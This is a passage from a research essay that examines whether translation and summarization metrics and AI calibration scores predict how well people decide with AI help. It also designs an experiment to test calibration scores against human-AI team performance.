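The last row of the table is a control, a model given neither the original text nor a reference. It therefore can't measure whether a translation is accurate, but its result on segments is within 0.05 of BLEU's. Much of the agreement on segments evidently doesn't require comparing the translation with the original.

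These rankings will probably keep changing. WMT (2026) again listed automatic evaluation among the tasks for its October conference.

### ROUGE

Lin introduced the ROUGE package in 2004 and tested it on summaries from three years of the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations in which many research groups summarized the same news articles. Human assessors had judged how much of a human summary's content each machine summary covered. Lin correlated the systems' average ROUGE scores with their average coverage. Several versions of ROUGE agreed well with the assessors on summaries of single articles, with some correlations in the high 0.90s, and on very short, headline-like summaries. Correlations that high were hard to reach for summaries of several articles at once. Using more than one reference summary improved the correlations, as did ignoring common words such as "the".

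The claim that ROUGE agrees with people rests on this evidence, which is good but narrow. The assessors compared summaries with a reference, which is roughly what ROUGE does by counting words. They did not rate how clear a summary was or whether a reader would learn what they needed from it. Callison-Burch and colleagues noted in 2006 that scores like ROUGE could share BLEU's weaknesses, since a good summary that uses different words from the reference scores low on both.

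Later studies of summarization found problems similar to those in translation. In 2015 Graham compared nearly 200 variants of ROUGE and found that the choice of variant mattered, that the usually recommended variants weren't the best, and that BLEU evaluated summaries about as well as ROUGE. In 2019 Peyrard found that metrics that agreed on summaries of average quality disagreed strongly on good ones, the range where modern systems score. There were too few human ratings of good summaries to show which metrics were most accurate. In 2020 Bhandari and colleagues collected human ratings for 25 recent systems and found that conclusions from the older data didn't always hold for these systems.

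In 2022, Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared ROUGE with human judgement using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE scores differed by as little as they usually do in published comparisons. Their best estimate of the correlation for those pairs was close to zero. This is consistent with Lin's results, because Lin's systems varied widely in quality and ROUGE scores separated the good ones from the bad ones. Researchers then used ROUGE to choose between nearly equal systems, a use nobody had tested.

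### Ratings and usefulness

All of these studies compared automatic scores with people's opinions of a text. There is much less evidence on whether the scores predict how well a text helps people do something. Of the 34 papers in Reiter's review, only one compared BLEU scores for whole systems with performance on a task. It tested programs that write descriptions to pick out an object, and all the correlations were low or negative. None of the 34 compared BLEU with results from real use. Reiter suspects that medical researchers wouldn't accept this kind of validation, and suggests that companies could help by publishing how BLEU relates to their own tests with customers.

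A translation can overlap almost entirely with the reference and still mislead its reader. Suppose a 20-word clause in a lease says that the tenant may not sublet, and the machine's translation differs from the reference only in leaving out "not". All 19 of its words match, as do 17 of 18 pairs of consecutive words, 15 of 17 triples and 13 of 16 runs of four. After the length penalty, the BLEU score is 0.86, about twice that of the Miami sentence. A tenant who sublet because of this translation could be evicted. Human raters would probably catch the error, but they might count it as one major mistake in an otherwise perfect document.

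In 2005, Dorr and colleagues tested whether ROUGE scores correlate with how well people can judge an article's relevance from a summary. People read either a news article's headline or a short summary of it and decided whether the article was relevant to a particular event, then later made the same decision from the full text. The headline or summary counted as successful if the two decisions matched. ROUGE scores correlated positively with this measure for both headlines and summaries, although the results seemed to depend on the style of the summary. When the researchers instead compared people's decisions with an official list of relevant articles, the correlations were weak or negative.

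The two measures differ because people disagree about what is relevant. Someone can get everything they need from a summary and still disagree with the official list, because they would have disagreed with it after reading the whole article too. The first measure is therefore the better test of a summary, and Dorr and colleagues prefer it. But the study also shows that, for the same texts, whether an automatic score looks useful can depend on how researchers define success in the task.

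In 2023, Moghe and colleagues tested whether a metric's score for a translation predicted whether a program would succeed with that translation. They translated questions and requests into English and gave them to English-only programs that answered questions, kept track of what a customer wanted in a conversation, or turned requests into commands. To avoid blaming the translation for the programs' own failures, they used only cases that the program handled correctly from the original English. The correlation between score and success was negligible for every metric they tried, including neural ones.

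This test is harder than most because it concerns single sentences, where metrics are weakest. The users were programs, which may fail over one misspelled name. People can often work out what a clumsy translation means, so the results might be better with them. Even the tested metrics that agree well with human ratings of whole systems, or that placed high at WMT, were not useful for deciding which translations were safe to pass on.

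### Where the comparison with calibration breaks down

BLEU counts the word sequences, such as word pairs, that a translation shares with a reference. This is useful only because it stands in for human judgements of quality, which are more expensive to collect. If BLEU stopped agreeing with those judgements, there would be no reason to keep it. ECE, however, estimates calibration, which is defined independently of whether it helps anyone make better decisions. A low correlation between ECE and team performance would therefore show that calibration isn't what limits the team, not that ECE measures calibration badly.

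ECE can measure calibration badly for other reasons, such as too few answers. Researchers can check for this without recruiting participants by simulating models whose true calibration error they know. They can't check BLEU this way because there is no formula for the true quality of a translation.

Unlike overlap scores, the Brier score also has a mathematical link to decisions, because it averages over decision thresholds. If it failed to predict how well real teams perform, the likely explanations would be that people don't take confidence at face value, have knowledge of their own, or use thresholds in a narrow range. Each would need a different remedy, and some remedies, such as changing how the confidence appears on the screen, wouldn't change the score.

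Translation researchers responded to BLEU's failures by training new metrics to predict human ratings. The same approach to confidence scores would mean training a score to predict how well people decide. But participants in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues decided better when the AI's confidence was exaggerated, so a score trained on their results would be higher for exaggerated confidence than for calibrated confidence. Such a score might be a good way to choose how to display confidence to those users for that task, but it wouldn't measure whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

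There may also be no single correlation between calibration scores and team performance. Readers, at least expert ones, mostly agree on whether a translation is good, so it makes sense to look for one metric that matches their judgments. But the value of a confidence score depends on who is using it, as it did with the imaginary assistants B and D. A calibration score could agree with team performance among novices and disagree with it among experts, and both results would be correct.

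A developer who reports a lower ECE as evidence that a new method helps users is using ECE as a proxy for usefulness, just as researchers use BLEU as a proxy for quality. That claim still needs to be tested with people, as BLEU was.

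## Designing a study to test calibration scores against team performance

To test whether calibration scores predict better decisions, researchers could give many groups of people the same answers from one model, show each group a different set of confidence scores, and compare the groups' final decisions. Each set would come from a different method of assigning a confidence score to every answer, such as asking the model for a percentage or measuring how often ten of its replies agree.

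### Choosing the task and the people

Interpreting a lease would be a reasonable task for the study. Participants could read a clause from a real lease, answer a question about what it allows, see a language model's answer, and then give a final answer. Lawyers would have to agree on the correct answers beforehand.

Devic and colleagues took their criteria for realistic benchmarks from work on model explanations by Chaleshtori and colleagues. Among suitable tasks, Chaleshtori and colleagues would prioritize those where mistakes do harm. GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, fails the criteria because most people can solve its problems without help.

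Participants should also make the decision itself, not just rate the model or predict its answer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photos of meals and a simulated AI's explanations of how fatty each meal was. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and others showed similar meals. People who had to predict the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar meals. People who judged the fat content themselves preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they noticed the AI's errors more often with the similar meals. Choosing a display by this second group's trust ratings alone would have meant choosing the one that was less useful for catching errors.

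The participants' ability matters as much as the task. In the accept-or-decide model, someone who is right 40% of the time alone is right 70% of the time with assistant A, B or C, so a study of such people would find no difference between the three. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone scores five percentage points higher with B than with A. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) recommends simulating an ideal participant before recruiting real ones. A small pilot would show how often people are right alone, and a simulation would then show the largest difference in team accuracy that the confidence methods could produce. If that difference is half a percentage point, the researchers need a different task or different participants.

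### What each group sees

Researchers should generate the model's answers once and show everyone the same ones, so that only the confidence differs between methods. This also makes the Brier score easier to interpret, because accuracy and the uncertainty term are then the same for every method, and scores can differ only in their calibration and resolution terms.

The study needs two more groups, one with no model and one that sees the model's answers but not its confidence. Subtracting the second group's accuracy from each method's accuracy gives the change in accuracy from seeing confidence. This doesn't change how the methods rank, but it shows whether the top method helped people or only did the least harm.

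Each participant should see only one method, because someone who learned that 80% means "probably wrong" under one method might carry that lesson over to the next.

Researchers can give each person 40 questions drawn at random from a pool of 1,000 and compute the scores on the whole pool. Using the same 40 questions for everyone would leave far too few for computing ECE. With ten equally full bins and 70% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated method would get an ECE of about 0.18 by chance on 40 questions, compared with about 0.04 on 1,000.

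To find out whether calibration scores are a good guide for developers, researchers should use methods that developers really choose between. To find out whether calibration itself helps people, they could take four signals with different AUROCs and show each on a calibrated, an overconfident and an underconfident scale. Rescaling keeps the order of a signal's values, so calibration and discrimination would vary independently across the 12 combinations.

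That second design gives good evidence about calibration, because each signal is its own comparison. Its evidence about discrimination is weaker than it looks, because the 12 groups share four signals and so have only four different AUROCs.

### Payment, first answers and feedback

Participants need a reason to look at the model's confidence. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows how a bonus can fail to provide one. In its imaginary experiment, people see a temperature forecast and decide whether to salt a parking lot. They lose 100 points if they don't salt on a freezing night and 10 if they salt on a warmer one. Each trial pays $1 minus one cent per point lost. An ideal participant who ignores the forecast and never salts earns an average of 92.0 cents a trial. Using the forecast perfectly raises that to 94.3 cents, and many people wouldn't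 study a chart for an extra 2.3 cents.

The same thing could easily happen in a study of confidence scores. Suppose participants working alone are right 60% of the time, and they earn 10 cents for each right answer over 40 questions. With B, they would earn $3.00 on average by using its confidence well and $2.80 by accepting all its answers. If the researchers instead paid 20 cents for a right answer and deducted 30 cents for a wrong one, participants who used B's confidence well would still average $3.00, but those who accepted all its answers would average only $2.00.

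Hullman and colleagues add that researchers should score decisions by the same rule they use to pay participants. Participants paid for accuracy should accept any answer more likely to be right than their own. If a researcher then counted each wrongly accepted answer as 19 times as bad as a wrongly rejected one, participants would appear reckless for responding sensibly to the payment rule.

People also need to know what the number means. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which claimed to find flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one version of the experiment.

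In an imaginary study of flight bookings, participants see an AI's prediction of whether a flight will be late, along with its "confidence in its prediction", but they aren't told how often flights are late or exactly which event the confidence is the probability of. Even an ideal participant couldn't work out when to book, so the study can't show that real participants booked badly.

In the lease study, the label could read "estimated chance that this answer is correct". If the method is overconfident, people who trust the label will accept too many answers. If they can't discover that the estimates are too high, their low accuracy measures the harm done by miscalibration and isn't evidence of poor judgement.

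The researchers should collect each person's own answer, and their confidence in it, before showing the model's, so that they can measure human alignment and see which right answers people abandoned after seeing the model's and which wrong ones they corrected. But answering first may change how people use advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Every group in the lease study would answer first, so the comparison between methods would still be fair, but the total uplift might be larger than in ordinary use. To measure that difference, the researchers could add a group that sees the question and the model's answer and confidence all at once.

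Whether to give participants feedback is a harder choice, because both options are realistic. Someone who asks about one lease may never learn whether the answer was right, while a housing adviser might find out for hundreds of answers. People in earlier experiments overcame badly scaled confidence when they got feedback, so the best solution is to give feedback to a random half of each group and analyze the halves separately. Hullman and colleagues point out that people learn little from any single trial, so the half with feedback needs many trials, and the analysis should separate its later answers from its first ones.

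### Scoring the methods and fixing the predictions

For each method, the researchers would compute ECE, the Brier score with its calibration and resolution terms, and AUROC. They should use the confidence values that participants saw, so if the screen rounds 87.3% to 90%, they should score 90%.

Measuring human alignment also requires people's first answers. With 12 methods and two comparison groups of 100 people each, the study would collect 56,000 first answers, about 56 per question in the pool. The alignment errors would be much more reliable than those from the earlier data on paintings and sarcasm, where each task had only about 32 items.

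The researchers should register in advance which score they expect to predict uplift, in which group, and how they will analyze it. Otherwise they could try all the scores and report only the one that predicted uplift. If five unrelated scores each have a 5% chance of a falsely significant result, the chance of at least one such result is 23%. The real scores overlap, which lowers that figure somewhat, but trying several outcomes or excluding some participants would raise it.

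Without feedback, people take confidence more or less at face value, so the theory and the earlier experiments suggest that methods with a smaller calibration term will lead to better decisions. With feedback, the advantage of good calibration should shrink over the 40 questions, while the advantage of a higher AUROC should remain. The study could also test whether the accept-or-decide calculation, with participants' measured accuracy as the threshold, predicts uplift better than the Brier score does. If so, that would suggest that the Brier score does worse because it averages over thresholds that few people have.

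These predictions are easiest to tell apart by comparing methods that the scores rank differently, such as A and C. Method A has a better ECE and Brier score than C but a worse AUROC. If every method that improves one score also improves the others, the study can't show which score matters for team performance.

### How many methods and how many decisions

The unit of analysis is the confidence method. Each method has one ECE, one Brier score and one team accuracy, so a study of 12 methods has 12 data points for its correlation, however many decisions it collects. Treating every decision as a separate data point would make the result look far more certain than it is.

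*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* reports an observational study of 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people on four tasks (painting, city, sarcasm and income). It concluded that people improved more after seeing the AI's confidence on tasks where that confidence could add more to their own judgements. The published figures give a correlation of 0.69 between the two, but with only four tasks, the 95% interval runs from about −0.81 to 0.99.

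The standard way to get such an interval converts the correlation $r$ to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k-3}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of methods. For a correlation of 0.5 over 12 methods, $z$ is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.33. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to correlations gives an interval from about −0.10 to 0.83. A correlation large enough to matter is therefore compatible with no relationship. The interval around 0.5 would exclude zero only with at least 16 methods.

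The number of decisions matters for a different reason. Each method's measured accuracy includes some luck, which weakens the correlation. Suppose the methods' true team accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points around 75%. With $n$ decisions per method, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/n}$, which is 2.2 points for 400 decisions and 0.7 for 4,000. A true correlation of 0.5 will on average appear as roughly

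$$0.5 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 2.2^2}} \approx 0.34 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.5 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 0.7^2}} \approx 0.47$$

These figures treat every decision as independent, but each participant makes 40 of them, and some people read leases better than others. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, then 4,000 decisions carry as much information as about 1,360 independent ones, and the expected correlations fall to 0.24 and 0.43. Adjusting for each person's accuracy before they saw the model would reverse part of that drop.

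For a fixed budget, it is better to test more methods with fewer decisions each. Here are three ways to divide 48,000 decisions when the true correlation is 0.5, again ignoring clustering by participant:

| Methods | Decisions per method | Expected correlation | Chance of a significant result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 4,000 | 0.47 | 34% |
| 30 | 1,600 | 0.44 | 69% |
| 60 | 800 | 0.40 | 89% |

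Finding 60 methods that really differ is difficult. Ten slightly different prompts for a percentage would probably produce similar scores, so together they would count for little more than one method. Researchers could add variety by having other models rate the fixed answers, or by including rescaled versions of some signals.

In the same paper's main experiment, which had a preregistered analysis, 421 participants guessed house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs. They were offered a bonus for accuracy. The AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. The researchers expected that AI to help more because it had more to add to people's own guesses.

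The AI that the paper's measure favored reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points on average, not significantly more than the other AI's 6.0 (p = 0.56). Among people who saw no explanations, it reduced errors slightly less than the other AI did (6.0 points against 6.3). It was clearly better only when people saw an explanation that highlighted where it could add something (6.9 against 5.3). The paper presents the overall result as support for its measure, but the support comes mostly from that one type of explanation. Even a clear overall advantage would have come from a single comparison between two models.

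### Outliers and restricted range

One very bad method can create a correlation between ECE and team accuracy, as very bad translation systems did for BLEU. Suppose 11 methods show no correlation between the two. If a twelfth is five standard deviations worse than their average on both, the correlation over all 12 is 0.68. A method that gives random or reversed confidence could easily have this effect. Such methods are useful for checking that participants pay attention, but the researchers should report the correlation with and without them.

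Testing a narrower range of methods weakens the correlation between ECE and team performance. If the correlation is 0.5 over a broad set of methods, it would be about 0.28 over a set whose ECEs vary half as much, and about 0.76 over one whose ECEs vary twice as much, even though a given change in ECE has the same effect on people in all three. Two good studies could therefore correctly report very different correlations.

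Reporting the slope as well as the correlation avoids much of this confusion. Suppose ECE has a standard deviation of 0.1 across methods and team accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A correlation of 0.5 between lower ECE and higher accuracy then means each 0.1 reduction in ECE goes with accuracy that is one percentage point higher on average. If the relationship is linear, this slope stays the same whether the range of ECEs is narrow or wide. Random error in measured team accuracy shrinks the correlation but not the slope, though it makes the slope less certain. Random error in measured ECE does shrink the slope, which is another reason to use a large pool of questions.

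A slope is also easier to use than a correlation. A developer can decide whether a gain of one percentage point is worth the trouble of recalibrating a model, but a correlation of 0.5 doesn't help with that decision.

### Telling a poor signal from poor use of it

Suppose the groups with assistants A and C, whose members are right 60% of the time alone, both end up with 69% accuracy. Their results look the same, but they have different problems. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a way to separate them. (These are not the Guo and colleagues who studied neural networks in 2017.)

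One method is to compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's first answer and the model's. The rational baseline is the accuracy the ideal decision-maker would get without seeing individual questions, by always following whichever of the two is more accurate overall. The rational benchmark is the accuracy the ideal decision-maker would get by also seeing each question's details and knowing how often each combination of details goes with a right answer.

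In the accept-or-decide model, the baseline is 70% with either assistant. The benchmark, which is the best possible result, is 70% with A and 75% with C. The group with A is one point below its benchmark and needs a better signal. The group with C is six points below, so it has useful information that it isn't using. Recalibrating the scores or giving people practice might help the group with C, but wouldn't help the group with A.

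Wu and colleagues call the first kind of shortfall information loss. In their parking-lot example, a display that shows only the average temperature has an information loss of 100%, because the average is 5°C every night and only the spread changes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* similarly distinguishes the value of a signal when people use it optimally from the value they get from it in practice.

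The six points that C's group loses can have two causes. Suppose people accept 80 of the 100 answers at confidence 1.0, of which 90% are right, and 60 of the 100 at 0.8, of which half are right. An ideal decision-maker who also accepted exactly 140 answers would take all 100 of the better ones and 40 of the others:

| | Accepted at 1.0 | Accepted at 0.8 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C's group | 80 | 60 | 69% |
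| Ideal, accepting the same number | 100 | 40 | 73% |
| Ideal, free to choose | 100 | 0 | 75% |

Two of the six points are lost by accepting too many answers, and four by accepting the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. Discrimination here means the person's ability to tell the cases apart, not the model's. A general warning to trust the model less could recover at most the two points of reliance loss. In real data, Guo and colleagues count only the questions where the person's first answer differs from the model's, because when the two answers match, it makes no difference which one the person follows.

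This analysis changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues on law-school admission questions. They suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirm that people over-relied on it, but calculate that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from combining their judgments with the AI's, so the experiment had almost no chance of finding complementarity.

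The benchmark is an estimate and is easy to set too high. If every question has a unique text, an analyst can "predict" each outcome perfectly by looking it up in the data. Guo and colleagues used this kind of upper limit in their main results, then grouped similar cases for a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions. The lease study could group questions by the model's confidence and the person's confidence, work out the ideal rule from half of the questions, and measure its accuracy on the other half.

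With a benchmark for every method, the researchers could also test separately whether the calibration scores predict the benchmark and whether the benchmark predicts what people achieve. If AUROC predicted the benchmark well but the benchmark didn't predict people's results, the score would be working as intended, and the researchers should improve the display or the training instead.

### Whether to report the scores now or test them first

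Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want calibration scores reported now, without waiting for studies like this. They argue that every benchmark result should include one, that leaderboards should add a column for it, and that reviewers should treat its absence as a flaw, like leaving out basic training settings. They think the obstacle is habit, since most benchmarks already supply the necessary data.

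Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite as evidence nine recent model reports that include no calibration results. They offer these as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere. The earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration results, and showed how training on human ratings affected them. They argue that this kind of training tends to make calibration worse, and that the problem persists because developers optimize what they measure. They also point to uses in which no person sees the model's confidence, such as models that grade other models or choose training data.

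Some newer system cards, the documents companies publish about a model's behavior, include related results. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy was slightly lower. Net accuracy depends partly on whether a model declines the questions it would probably get wrong, but this tests its confidence at only one threshold. If a wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining scores zero, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The result doesn't show whether the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, which the tenant would need to know.

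Devic and colleagues would put studies with people ahead of further improvements in the scores. One objection they address is that simple benchmarks lay the groundwork and more complex evaluations can come later. They reply that early choices can send a field in the wrong direction. For example, research on explaining AI decisions was mostly technical at first and turned to users only after several experiments found that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse.

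The other objection is that studies with people are slow and expensive. Devic and colleagues reply that deploying a bad system costs more, and cite a sepsis detection tool from the healthcare software company Epic. The tool performed poorly in use, and clinicians came to trust it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions. This example is a good argument for testing systems where people will use them, but a weaker one for studies of confidence scores, because checking the tool's accuracy on new patients could have revealed the poor performance without an experiment on users.

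A company that trains language models could easily afford the lease study, though it would be expensive for a student project. With 12 methods and two comparison groups, the study needs 1,400 people. The house-price experiment paid each person $3 plus a bonus of up to $3. At that rate, the lease study would cost at most $8,400 before the recruitment site's fees. Reading leases takes longer than guessing house prices, but even at five times that rate the total would be $42,000. A study of doctors would cost far more.

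The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Adding a column to a results table takes little effort and would give later studies more methods to compare. But developers might start competing on it before anyone knew whether it mattered to users. If the column were ECE, an assistant like A would get a perfect score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recognize this weakness, but they also consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment. The experiments with feedback suggest that this is not true for people who use a system every day.

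Developers could publish the confidence and correctness label for every answer to avoid choosing a score too early. Anyone could then compute ECE, the Brier score or AUROC from the same file, and could rescore older models if studies with people showed that a different score better predicted team performance.
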